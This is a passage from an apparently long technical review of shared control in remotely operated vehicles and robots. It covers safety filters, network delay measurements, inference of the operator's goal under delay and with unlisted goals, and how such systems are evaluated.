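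The drawback is the amount of calculation required. Javdani and colleagues cite a proof that even a much simpler problem, in which an assistant suggests actions and the user accepts or rejects them, is PSPACE-complete, which makes an efficient exact solution very unlikely. They also describe a method that learns during the task how willing a person is to adapt, but consider it impractical for continuous movement. In addition, a strategy that relies on subtle signals works only if the operator has learned them, and someone who takes over an unfamiliar vehicle for two minutes probably hasn't. For remote driving, the most useful part of the idea may be the simplest, which is to treat any resistance from the operator as evidence that the belief is wrong.

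### Who should prevail?

Jiang and colleagues argue that the operator should be the main decision-maker, because companies call in remote operators for exceptional situations that need human judgement. Their filter still overrides the operator on safety. Guo and colleagues similarly let the operator override the robot's soft task but not its hard one.

This division works well as long as the vehicle detects danger correctly. In the study with the fork, the robot's estimate of where a bite of food was could sometimes be slightly off. Participants saw the error and tried to correct it, but the assistance kept moving the fork back. On a road, the equivalent would be a car that stays stopped because its software has misidentified a plastic bag as a rock. An operator who can never overrule the software cannot do the job they were called in for.

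The opposite failure occurred in the Austin school-bus case, where the car had stopped correctly and a remote agent's mistaken answer set it moving again. An arbitration rule that always favoured the more cautious party would have kept the car stopped, but it would also leave cars stranded behind harmless objects such as plastic bags.

A better approach might be to treat the agent's answer as evidence instead of an order. As an invented example, suppose a car's perception system estimates a 90% probability that a school bus has its signals on, and agents get such questions wrong 2% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the probability is still about 16%. That is much too high to drive past a bus that may be loading children, so the car should ask a second agent. If the car's initial estimate had been 50%, the same answer would have reduced it to 2%.

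The car needs to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm. Waiting behind a school bus for a second opinion delays the car by a few seconds, while driving past could kill a child. For the plastic bag, the car could let the operator override its decision but limit the speed to a crawl, much as Tesla caps the speed of its remote drivers. If the bag turned out to be a rock, the car would hit it slowly. This would not be acceptable if the object might be a person.

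## Communication delay

Video delay is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. Command delay is the time between a movement of the operator's wheel and the matching movement in the vehicle. The sum of the two is the shortest time in which an operator can see the effect of their own steering, and meanwhile the vehicle keeps moving:

| Total delay | Car at 10 m/s (36 km/h) | KTH car at 0.3 m/s |
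|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 m | 3 cm |
| 0.3 s | 3 m | 9 cm |
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 15 cm |
| 4 s | 40 m | 1.2 m |

The operator's reaction time comes on top of this.

### Where half a second goes

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both delays on a research car in Luxembourg. They attached motion sensors to the steering wheel at the operator's desk and to the one in the car. When the car's wheel began to turn, a light came on in front of the camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen recorded when it appeared there. The table gives the medians, with the width of the range that contains the middle half of the measurements in brackets:

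| Network | Command delay | Video delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4G | 318 ms (61) | 202 ms (20) | 516 ms (65) |
| 5G | 311 ms (49) | 190 ms (22) | 498 ms (56) |

On 5G, the network added only about 10 ms to the commands and 15 ms to the video. Provost and colleagues estimate by subtraction that the car's steering system added about 270 ms and the camera about 120 ms. Even with no network delay, the total delay would have been more than 470 ms.

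Other recent measurements of video delay are similar. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports an average of 202 ms over 5G. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports delays of mostly 150 to 160 ms between camera and screen in a laboratory. On the streets of Modena, the network added 2 to 3 ms with roadside radio and 18 to 20 ms with 5G.

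The Luxembourg car was parked, so it didn't experience the worst delays. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, drove around Minneapolis while sending recorded camera images over a commercial network. With lightly compressed video from one camera, the median network delay was 73.5 ms, but 29.2% of the images took more than 100 ms to arrive and be decoded. When the connection slowed down, images queued up in the car. In one case, the network delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. They often occurred when the car switched from one mast to another.

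Stronger compression reduced the share of images delayed by more than 100 ms to about 0.5%, but it also reduced picture quality. Commands contain far less data and had a median delay of 17 ms, although more than a third exceeded the industry's 20 ms target. These figures exclude delays from the camera and the steering system.

The robotaxi companies' figures are for remote assistance, which *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as less sensitive to delay than direct control. Waymo reports a median of 150 ms each way for its American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, information takes 300 ms to travel from a Motional car to the operator and 80 ms back. May Mobility reports a worst case of 500 ms.

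### Checking commands on board

Under the KTH guarantee, a command that arrives late is no more dangerous than one given carelessly, as long as the vehicle checks the command against its current position just before carrying it out.

The delay therefore makes the location of the safety check important. Suppose the KTH car is seven centimetres from a wall and driving towards it at 0.3 m/s, which is still allowed. A filter at the operator's station approves another step at that speed, but the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. By then the car is one centimetre from the wall, where the highest safe speed is zero. A filter on board would block the command. The KTH trial was exposed to this problem because its controller ran at the operator's station.

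An on-board filter must still allow for delays inside the vehicle. In the Luxembourg car, most of the 270 ms attributed to the steering system would occur after the filter. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 2.7 metres in 270 ms, so the filter should check where the car will be when the command takes effect.

### Control barrier functions

The KTH filter needs sets of safe positions calculated in advance. A control barrier function replaces them with a formula, $h(x)$, which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. In every safe state, the vehicle must have at least one input that satisfies

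$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The safety margin may therefore shrink by at most a fixed fraction in each step. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the short proof that this is enough. After $k$ steps, the margin is at least $(1-\lambda)^k$ times the original, which can never be negative. In continuous time, the condition is $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ for a positive constant $\gamma$.

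For the simple parking model, $h$ can be the distance to the wall. Allowing for the worst disturbance of one centimetre, the condition for a speed $v$ towards the wall is $0.2v + 0.01 \le \lambda h$:

| Distance from the wall | Highest speed with $\lambda = 0.5$ | As $\lambda$ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 7 cm | 0.125 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 3 cm | 0.025 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

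The last column matches the limits from the reachability calculation. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the car slow down earlier and more gently, but the filter then overrides the operator more often.

To choose a command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_u\; \|u - u^H\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

If the operator's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes it "as little as necessary" (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026). Suppose the vehicle is three centimetres from the wall and the operator commands 0.3 m/s towards it and 0.1 m/s along it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.025 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The problem is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared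 distance under linear conditions, and computers can solve a small one very quickly.

Distance alone is a suitable $h$ only because this model car can stop instantly. For a car that needs room to brake, $h$ must also depend on speed.

### The Wisconsin design

*Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay-Compensated Safety Filtering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2025) combines such a filter with a correction for late commands. In the simulation, a car drives itself on a three-lane highway until a warning system prompts a remote driver to take over. The driver's commands then pass through three stages on board the car.

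**Delay compensator.** The car receives the command that the driver gave $\tau$ seconds ago, $u(t-\tau)$, and estimates the one they are giving now, $\hat u(t)$. The estimate changes at the rate

$$\dot{\hat u}(t) = \dot u(t-\tau) + k_1\big[\dot u(t-\tau) - \dot{\hat u}(t-\tau)\big] + k_2\big[u(t-\tau) - \hat u(t-\tau)\big]$$

The first term assumes that the driver is still moving the controls at the same speed as $\tau$ seconds ago. The other two terms correct the error by comparing each command, once it arrives, with the earlier estimate for the same moment.

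If a driver turns the wheel steadily at 20 degrees per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds leaves the received command 4 degrees behind. The compensator eventually eliminates this gap. But when the driver stops turning, the car doesn't receive the change for 0.2 seconds, so the estimate overshoots by 4 degrees. The compensator also doesn't help when the driver brakes suddenly, because the earlier commands don't predict it.

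The filter needs to predict how the car will respond to the throttle and brakes, but its engine model is only approximate. A disturbance observer compares the predicted acceleration with the actual change in speed and estimates the difference. If the model predicts braking at 2 m/s² and the car slows at only 1.5 m/s², the filter can brake harder to make up for it.

**Barrier-function filter.** The filter keeps the car outside an ellipse around each nearby vehicle:

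$$h = \left(\frac{d_{\text{long}}}{\Lambda_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_{\text{lat}}}{\Lambda_2}\right)^2 - 1$$

Here $d_{\text{long}}$ and $d_{\text{lat}}$ are the distances along and across the car's direction of travel. In the traffic experiment, $\Lambda_1$ was 10 and $\Lambda_2$ was 4. Because the throttle changes the speed first and the distance only later, the filter applies the barrier condition to $\dot h + \lambda h$, which also reflects how fast the gap is closing. The optimisation weights changes in throttle and steering separately, so designers can decide which the filter alters first.

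The warning system predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and uses the smallest predicted distance to any of them as its score. In this score, 20 metres ahead counts as much as one metre to the side. Because predictions can be wrong, the system calibrates itself with a statistical method called conformal prediction. It compares each new score with the scores it predicted in earlier cases that turned out to be unsafe, and issues a warning unless the new score is higher than nearly all of them.

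If the collection contains $n$ unsafe cases and the designers choose a tolerance $\epsilon$, the probability of a warning in an unsafe situation is at least

$$1 - \epsilon - \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 cases and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this is 94%. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that warned all the time would satisfy it. The guarantee also requires new situations to be statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues could arrange this in a simulator by generating all the scenes at random in the same way. On real roads, a change in the weather or a new city could break the assumption.

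### What the Wisconsin simulations tested

In the first experiment, the remotely operated vehicle was behind a slow vehicle, and the driver's input was fixed at full throttle with no steering. The filter needed the disturbance observer to brake in time. When changes to throttle and steering had equal weight, the filter steered around the slow vehicle instead, although the driver had not steered. This was safe in the simulation, but it could confuse a remote driver, who would see the swerve only after it had begun.

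In the second experiment, a person drove with a steering wheel and pedals along a curved road in random traffic, with a constant command delay of 200 ms. At one point, the system issued a warning and the driver took over about 0.2 seconds later but did not brake promptly. The filter overrode the driver and kept the car outside the ellipses. An operator busy with another car would probably take much longer to respond.

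The results are good evidence for the observer, because the researchers ran the same scenario without it. They did not run a similar comparison for the compensator. Its output stayed synchronized with the driver's original commands, but the experiment doesn't show whether that made the drive safer or whether the filter would have handled the late commands without the compensator. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many people drove. They also ignored video delay and left varying command delays for later work.

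### Steering by an old picture

A safety filter cannot fix the steering errors that video delay causes. It can stop a car from hitting a wall, but if the operator turns half a second too late and misses the bay, the filter allows the turn as long as it is safe. It also allows the operator's correction, and a second correction if the first is wrong too.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, studied this effect without a human in the loop. A computer program in the operator's place kept a simulated car in its lane at 30 km/h, using only the delayed video and the car's speed. The researchers added fixed delays to a system that already had a video delay of about 62 ms, and made 30 runs under each condition:

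| Added video delay | Added command delay | Measured video delay | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 | 136 ms | 93.3% |
| 150 ms | 0 | 211 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 | 287 ms | 36.7% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 211 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 287 ms | 10% |

The program steered toward a part of the road that the car had already passed, overshot and corrected too late, so the car swung from side to side. Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms of added delay, but their results fall most steeply between 75 and 150 ms.

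The fourth and fifth rows both have a total added delay of 225 ms. The car completed 11 of 30 runs in one case and 9 of 30 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the total delay matters more than how it is split between video and commands.

These thresholds may not apply to human drivers, who can respond to delay by slowing down or learning to steer early, whereas the program did neither. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* describes a video delay of about 200 ms as safe enough below 20 km/h, although half of the simulated runs failed at a similar delay and a higher speed.

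Ding and Eskandarian (2026), in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, tested a system with a human in the loop after running simulations in which a simple controller acted as the operator. Their small neural network runs on the vehicle and learns during the drive how wind, slopes and other disturbances push it away from the commanded speed and path. It corrects these errors immediately, without waiting for the operator to notice them.

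In the human tests, the operator drove a one-tenth-scale car over a 4G network. Commands took about 100 ms to arrive and the return signal took 300 ms. The researchers then raised the command delay to as much as 500 ms. At this delay and a target speed of 2 m/s outdoors, the largest speed error was 1.3 m/s without assistance and 0.6 m/s with it. In lane changes at 1.2 m/s, the car went as much as 15 cm over the lane border without assistance, but stayed at least 20 cm inside it with assistance. The lane figures are averages of three trials, and the paper does not give the number of operators.

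Ding and Eskandarian also prove that the car's tracking error stays within a bound that doesn't depend on the delay, but this error is relative to the path the car calculates from the delayed commands. If the operator turns too late because the picture is old, the car will follow the late turn accurately. The network doesn't enforce safety limits, so the vehicle would still need a separate filter.

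### Delay and goal inference

Delay can also make a controller infer the wrong goal, because a command that suited a goal when the operator chose it may no longer suit it on arrival. Suppose that the KTH car can reach P1 only until it crosses a certain line in the aisle, but can reach P2 from anywhere. An operator who wants P1 sees the car 12 cm from the line and moves it forward at 0.2 m/s to prepare for the turn. Half a second passes between the moment in the picture and the command's arrival, including the operator's reaction time. In that time, the car moves 10 cm:

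| | State in the picture | State on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the line | 12 cm | 2 cm |
| Highest forward speed that is safe for P1 | 0.3 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Does 0.2 m/s fit P1? | Yes | No |
| Does 0.2 m/s fit P2? | Yes | Yes |

Gao and colleagues' rule would compare the command with the state when the command arrives and permanently reduce the belief in P1 to zero, even though the operator did nothing to rule out P1.

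The observation model that treats 5% of commands as slips would do only slightly better, because this command would reduce the estimated probability of P1 from 50% to about 5%. If the command is instead judged against the state shown in the picture, where all commands fit both bays, the probability stays at 50%.

The remedy is to use two different states. The vehicle should judge the operator's intent against the state they saw and judge safety against the present state:

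1. The vehicle puts a time stamp on every video image and keeps a record of its own states and safe control sets for the last few seconds.
2. The operator's desk attaches the time stamp of the displayed image to each command.
3. When the command arrives, the vehicle looks up its state at that time, $x_s$, and updates the belief with $P(u^H \mid x_s, i)$.
4. It then checks whether the command is safe in its present state, $x_k$.

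This is inferred from how such controllers work, and no published study seems to have tested it. The necessary equipment exists. Khalil and Kwon hide a time stamp in the pixels of each image and add one to every command, and Provost and colleagues synchronised the clocks at both ends to within about 13 microseconds. If the delay were constant, the vehicle could look back by a fixed amount, but it needs the time stamps on a network like the one in Minneapolis, where the delay varies.

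The image on screen when an operator issues a command only approximates what they were reacting to, because people respond to what they saw a few tenths of a second earlier. The vehicle should therefore interpret the command using a slightly earlier image. An experienced operator may instead steer for where they expect the vehicle to be. If the image freezes, many commands will carry the same time stamp, and the controller should not count them all as independent evidence of the operator's goal.

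The remedy also corrects only the belief about the operator's goal. In the example, 0.2 m/s is still safe for P2, so the controller would carry out the command under the KTH arbitration rule, and the car would cross the line and be unable to reach P1. To prevent this, the controller would need an extra rule for commands that suited a likely goal when the operator's picture was taken but would now make that goal unreachable. It could slow the car to 0.05 m/s, which keeps both bays available, until the operator has seen a newer picture.

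In the closest experiment, *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021), a humanoid robot compensates for round-trip delays of about 0.5 to 2 seconds by inferring the operator's task from the first part of a movement, then predicting the rest and carrying out the prediction. A car that did the same would start turning into P1 before the operator's command to turn arrived. This would save time if the inference was right, but if it was wrong, the operator would see the mistake only after another video delay.

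## Goals missing from the list and changes of mind

Most of the methods described so far assume that the operator's goal is on a finite list and stays the same until the vehicle reaches it. Gao and colleagues' update rule, for example, has no step for a change of mind.

Suppose an ambulance enters the KTH car park soon after the start. The operator wants to pull over beside P2, let the ambulance pass and then decide where to park, but pulling over is not on the list of goals.

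### Certainty about a goal nobody has

The controller's probabilities for P1 and P2 must add up to 1, even if the operator wants neither. Suppose that 2% of operators who want P2 would give a command that brings the car to the edge of the aisle, compared with 0.5% of those who want P1. The command is unlikely under either goal, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio, which is four to one. From an even starting belief, three such commands raise the belief in P2 to 98.5%, although an operator who wants P2 has only an 8 in a million chance of giving all three, if the commands are independent.

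In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot arm following the best path to a goal that was missing from the software's list of two. The estimated probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to almost 1. A system that shared control according to this probability would have left the user with no control.

The effect on the car depends on the arbitration rule. The KTH controller would let the operator stop beside P2, because a stop there is safe. It would intervene only if a command fitted neither bay, for example because the operator was steering close to an obstacle to make room. Its belief-weighted correction would then favour P2 unless the correction for P1 was at least 64 times smaller. A controller that blends commands according to the entropy of the belief would do more harm. With a 98.5% belief in P2,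 it would give the automation 89% of the weight and pull the car into the bay.

### Obstruction without a collision

A test that counted only collisions would miss cases where the car avoids every obstacle but still obstructs the operator. For example, if a full-sized car turned into P2 against the operator's wishes and the operator then braked, the car's tail might block the aisle and the ambulance.

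The KTH design's safe control sets do not depend on the belief about the operator's goal, so better inference cannot fix a rule that is too strict. If the only room to pull over were outside the car park's boundary, the controller would block the operator even after inferring the goal correctly.

### Adding "none of these"

The simplest remedy is to add a hypothesis that the operator wants something else. It needs its own observation model, and since the goal could be anything, a natural choice is to make all commands equally likely. Suppose that there are ten kinds of command, so each has a probability of 10% under "none of these". If this hypothesis starts at 5% and the bays share the rest equally, the three commands have the following effect:

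| Commands so far | Belief in P2 with two goals | Belief in P2 with the extra hypothesis | Belief in "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 56% | 30% |
| 2 | 94% | 27% | 71% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 7% | 93% |

The remedy works here because the commands are improbable for both bays. It works less well if the operator first drives along the aisle, where every command looks like the start of a normal drive to P2. If each of these commands is four times as likely under P2 as under "none of these", then after 20 of them "none of these" is so improbable that it takes another 19 commands, or almost four seconds, to become more probable than P2.

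The controller also has to do something useful when "none of these" is the most likely option, even though it has no destination to propose and no safe control set for an unknown task. Designers could give it a set based only on the safety conditions, containing every command that leaves the car able to stay inside the car park and away from obstacles. The operator could then wait anywhere safe, even if the car could no longer reach a bay from there.

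### Measuring how well the goals explain the commands

Setting the consistency parameter $\beta$ of the noisy-rational model to 0 makes all commands equally likely. A controller can estimate $\beta$ during the drive instead of fixing it. If the estimate is low even for the best-fitting goal, the operator may want something that isn't on the list.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea to predict where pedestrians would walk near a small drone. Their software can maintain a joint belief over destinations $g$ and about ten values of $\beta$:

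$$b_{t+1}(\beta, g) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t;\, \beta, g)\; b_t(\beta, g)$$

When a person walks straight to a known destination, the high values of $\beta$ become more probable and the prediction narrows. If they walk somewhere unexpected, the low values become more probable and the prediction spreads out, so the drone stays farther away from them.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. A drone with an adaptive $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance from them, while drones with a fixed high or low $\beta$ came closer. In another test, people visited two listed destinations and then an unlisted one. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner. These results concern bystanders, and the recorded people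 could not react to the drone.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to people who guide a robot arm. They also describe its main weakness. A wrong goal on the list may explain the input fairly well, and the software then treats the difference as slight noise. Adding more goals can make this worse, because a longer list is more likely to contain a passable explanation. Pulling over beside P2 is an example, since it differs from parking in P2 only at the end.

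### How much control the operator gets back

Zurek and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much to help. In slightly simplified notation, their confidence in goal $g$ is

$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2(\lambda + E_g)}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $k$ is the number of components in a command, and $\lambda$ is a constant that limits the estimate early on. $E_g$ is the extra cost of the operator's route compared with the best route to $g$. The system finds the most likely goal and gives the operator a share of $\min(1, 1/\hat\beta_g)$ in the blended command. If the confidence is 1 or less, the operator has full control.

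For the ambulance example, let the cost be the car's distance from its target in metres, added up over all steps. The operator drives straight towards P2 for ten steps, then stops. Each step spent waiting one metre from the target adds 1 to the extra cost. With two velocity components and an illustrative $\lambda$ of 1, the operator's share is:

| Time since stopping | Share if stopped 1 m from the target | Share if stopped 0.5 m from the target |
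|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10% | 10% |
| 1 s | 40% | 23% |
| 2 s | 55% | 30% |
| 4 s | 70% | 37% |
| 10 s | 85% | 43% |

At half a metre, the share never rises above 50%, however long the operator waits. The closer the unlisted goal is to a listed one, the less control the operator gets back. The result also depends on the units. If the designers measured distance in centimetres, the operator would regain full control after one step of waiting, but a slightly clumsy approach to P2 would also switch off the help. The designers would therefore have to calibrate the cost with recordings of real drives.

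The table assumes that the car really stops. If the assistance pulls the car towards P2 instead, the extra cost grows more slowly and the system's confidence stays high for longer.

In Zurek and colleagues' user study, 11 people controlled the simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, the method did about as well as ordinary blending, which adjusts its help based on the distance to the predicted goal. For two unlisted tasks, reaching a new place and pouring from a cup, the method required significantly less effort than ordinary blending and followed the intended path more closely. Ordinary blending forced some users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring. The method's results on these tasks were close to those without assistance, as expected from a system that hands control back.

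The system could also learn a missing task from five demonstrations. It then reduced the effort of pouring and made the movement more efficient. For the simpler reaching task, it reduced effort but not error. Learning from demonstrations suits a household robot that will repeat the task. It does not suit a remote operator making a one-off manoeuvre, such as giving way to an ambulance, who needs the controller to stop interfering immediately and cannot demonstrate the manoeuvre five times first.

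Poor steering can look like an unlisted goal. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen with an operator whose inputs are very noisy, and in remote driving a bad picture or a long delay could have the same effect. Handing control back would then withdraw help just when the operator was struggling. The safety filter should therefore stay on, however confident the system is about the goal. If the car has stopped, the controller could also show a prompt such as "Still parking?" to distinguish a change of plan from a difficult manoeuvre.

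### Allowing for a change of mind

An operator may also switch from one listed goal to another, for example if somebody else is about to take P1. If each command multiplies the odds of the intended bay by four, 20 commands towards P1 raise its odds from even to about a trillion to one. After a change of mind, it takes another 20 commands towards P2 to bring the odds back to even.

The usual remedy is a transition model, which gives the goal a small probability $q$ of changing at each step. Before applying Bayes' rule, the controller mixes the old beliefs:

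$$\tilde b(1) = (1-q)\,b(1) + q\,b(2), \qquad \tilde b(2) = (1-q)\,b(2) + q\,b(1)$$

This sets a floor, because each bay has a probability of at least $q$ before every new command. A command that fits only P2 can still reduce the belief in P1 to zero, but the next step raises it to $q$ again. (The KTH controller would also have to recheck whether the car can reach P1, since it never restores a task it has classified as infeasible.)

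The floor reduces confidence somewhat. The next table shows the effect after 20 commands towards P1, followed by a switch to P2. The last column shows the highest possible belief if each command multiplies the odds by only 1.1, as might happen on a straight approach.

| Chance of switching per step | Highest belief with strong evidence | Commands until P2 is ahead | Commands until P2 reaches 95% | Highest belief with weak evidence |
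|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit below 100% | 21 | 23 | No limit below 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 5 | 7 | 99% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 3 | 6 | 91% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 2 | 5 | 70% |

Even a tiny floor provides most of the benefit, since increasing $q$ from 0.1% to 1% saves only one command on the way to 95%. The increase also prevents a controller with weak evidence from ever reaching a 95% threshold, so it might never start to help. At five steps per second, a $q$ of 1% means one change of mind every 20 seconds on average, which seems too frequent for parking, while 0.1% means one every 200 seconds.

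The belief also fades while the operator waits. If a stop is equally likely under both goals and $q$ is 1%, a belief of 99.7% falls to 68% after ten seconds. This is reasonable if operators often reconsider while stopped, but a nuisance if they usually continue to the same bay.

A transition model can only move belief between listed goals, so it does not solve the ambulance problem by itself, but it works well with "none of these". In the earlier case with 20 commands along the aisle, if the switching probability were 1%, divided equally between the alternatives, "none of these" would overtake P2 after four commands instead of 19. Once the ambulance had passed, the belief could return to P2 just as quickly.

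Fisac and colleagues use a similar mixing step for $\beta$, so that old observations gradually lose their influence. Panagopoulos and colleagues also include a transition model in their method for remotely driven robots.

### GUIDER: a map instead of a list

GUIDER (Global User Intent Dual-phase Estimation for Robots) dispenses with the written list. In the version that Contreras and colleagues tested in 2025, a wheeled robot with an arm divides its map into cells five centimetres wide and gives each cell a score between 0 and 1. The score is the highest of three values:

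- a background value, which is higher near objects the operator might want to use
- a motion value, which is higher near the places the robot would reach in 5, 10 and 30 seconds if it kept its current velocity
- a combined value, which spreads outwards from cells where motion and nearby objects agree

The cell with the highest score is the predicted destination. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a low score in one cell doesn't force a high score in another. Motion evidence also decays, so the prediction can change when the operator changes their mind.

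In two of the five simulated tasks, the researchers sent the operator to a second area after they had reached the first. Stability is the share of time after the first correct prediction for which the prediction stays correct. GUIDER's median stability was 100% in both tasks, compared with 71.3% and 60.5% for Panagopoulos and colleagues' method, even though that method has a transition model. With five participants per task, these differences are promising but uncertain. GUIDER was no faster overall, and when the operator drove straight to one area, its median prediction came 7.5 seconds later than the other method's.

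The comparison tests changes of mind but not missing goals, because the researchers gave the older method a list of all four areas. It also favours destinations with objects in them. An operator pulling over for an ambulance may stop on empty tarmac, which starts with a background value of only 0.02. GUIDER updates its map only after the robot has moved 30 centimetres, so a car that had already stopped would provide no new evidence.

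*GUIDER* (2026) tested only the part of the system that predicts what an arm will grasp. The software finds objects or graspable regions in the camera image, then updates their probabilities as the arm moves. The correct target was among the candidates in all 20 steps. Stability averaged 96.4%, with a low of 67.4% for one of several small, similar tea bags. Although the system needs no list in advance, it builds one when the operator starts an analysis and keeps it fixed until the next, so an ambulance that arrived in between could not change the candidates.

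### CASPER: goals proposed by a language model

Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, used a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to write the list during the task. The system watches while a person controls a two-armed robot on wheels, and works in four steps:

1. The model looks at the scene and proposes possible tasks, each combining a skill with an object, such as "pour into the pan".
2. A second request asks the model to choose one of them, based on recent images and the robot's movement.
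3. The system makes this request several times in parallel and continues only if enough of the answers agree.
4. The person accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key. If they accept, the robot carries out the task.

The person keeps control while the model works, so a slow answer doesn't stop the robot. The model also uses general knowledge that older, geometric methods lack. When a person moved a jar of pasta close to a box of sweetener on the way to a pan, those methods predicted that the person wanted to pour the pasta into the box, while CASPER predicted the pan.

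Thirteen people used the robot for tasks such as fetching a toy and taking it through a door:

| Method | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| Manual control | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Inference from distance to each goal | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayesian inference | 45.0% | 253.1 s |

The comparison with manual control measures the whole system, including the robot's skill at carrying out tasks. The comparison with the other two methods is more informative about inference, because those methods used the same skills as CASPER and received from it the skill the person wanted. Some participants complained that CASPER was slow to respond.

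CASPER's list isn't restricted to a fixed set of objects, but it is limited to eight skills, including picking up, pouring, pressing buttons and driving to a landmark. The second request instructs the model to choose only from the proposed tasks, with no "none of these" option. If pulling over is missing from the proposals, the answers may disagree, in which case the system makes no suggestion. They may also all agree on P2, because repeated requests to the same model can produce the same mistake. The operator could reject that suggestion, but would have to do so while making way for an ambulance.

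### What would have to hold for vehicles

GUIDER and CASPER were tested on robots that handle objects in mostly static scenes. To achieve similar results on a road, the software would have to keep up with traffic. A car at 10 m/s would travel nearly 50 metres in the time GUIDER takes to analyse the scene once. At that speed, GUIDER's 30-second projection would extend 300 metres in a straight line, so it would have to follow the road instead.

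The software would also need to recognise destinations that aren't objects, such as a gap at the kerb, and reasons for a manoeuvre that may not be visible ahead, such as an ambulance behind the car. A language model might propose "pull over and let the ambulance pass" if it received images from the rear camera or the sound of the siren. The car would then need a tested pull-over manoeuvre, just as CASPER's robot needs a skill for pouring.

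Finally, the controller would need a safe control set for the goal it had just inferred. This set is quick to compute in the simple KTH model, but the more realistic parking tree from 2024 took 65 seconds to build. Until the new set was ready, the controller could enforce only the general safety conditions and leave the operator to pull over.

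## Testing these systems with people and vehicles

A good test of shared autonomy measures separately whether the controller infers the right goal, whether the vehicle drives safely, and how tiring the operator finds the help. One successful drive shows little about which parts of the system worked. For example, the car may park safely even though the controller inferred the wrong bay, or the operator may find the help exhausting even though the inference was right.

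### Five things to measure

| What | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Inference | Share of the drive with the right goal on top, number of switches, time left to help once the guess has settled |
| Safety | Collisions, smallest distance to an obstacle, how often and how far the filter changes a command |
| Task performance | Time, path length, distance from the centre of the bay |
| Workload | Questionnaires, usually NASA-TLX, which covers mental, physical and time pressure, effort, frustration and perceived success |
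| Sense of control | Ratings of statements about being in control |

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), a joystick study of shared autonomy, scores goal inference by the share of time steps in which the predicted goal is correct and by the number of times the prediction switches. Every condition used the same inference software, but the prediction switched significantly less often when the interface gave people feedback. The score therefore depends on the display and the operator as well as the algorithm, so a fair comparison of two algorithms needs the same display for both.

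The share of time a method guesses correctly also doesn't show when it was correct. Suppose a drive takes ten seconds and the vehicle can no longer reach the other bay after four. A method that picks the wrong bay for the first four seconds and the right one for the last six scores 60%, although it was never right while it could have helped. Recording the method's belief at fixed moments before the other bay goes out of reach would show this.

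Neither score reflects confidence. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the inferred and true distributions of goals. If $g^*$ is certainly the right bay, the divergence from the truth to the belief is $-\log b(g^*)$. A belief of 90% in the right bay gives a divergence of 0.11, 60% gives 0.51, and 1% gives 4.6. This heavy penalty for confident mistakes suits a controller that helps more as it becomes more certain. The KTH belief update can reduce the belief in the right bay to zero, which would make the score infinite.

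Operators' sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. In the 66-person study by Chaubey and colleagues, participants agreed more strongly that the simulated robot "accurately followed my actions" when they had assistance, even though their commands were altered only when they were assisted. A collision sent the robot back to its last goal, which may have felt like a greater loss of control than a small correction. Researchers therefore need to log how each command differed from what the machine did, as well as collect ratings.

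### From simulated operators to full-size cars

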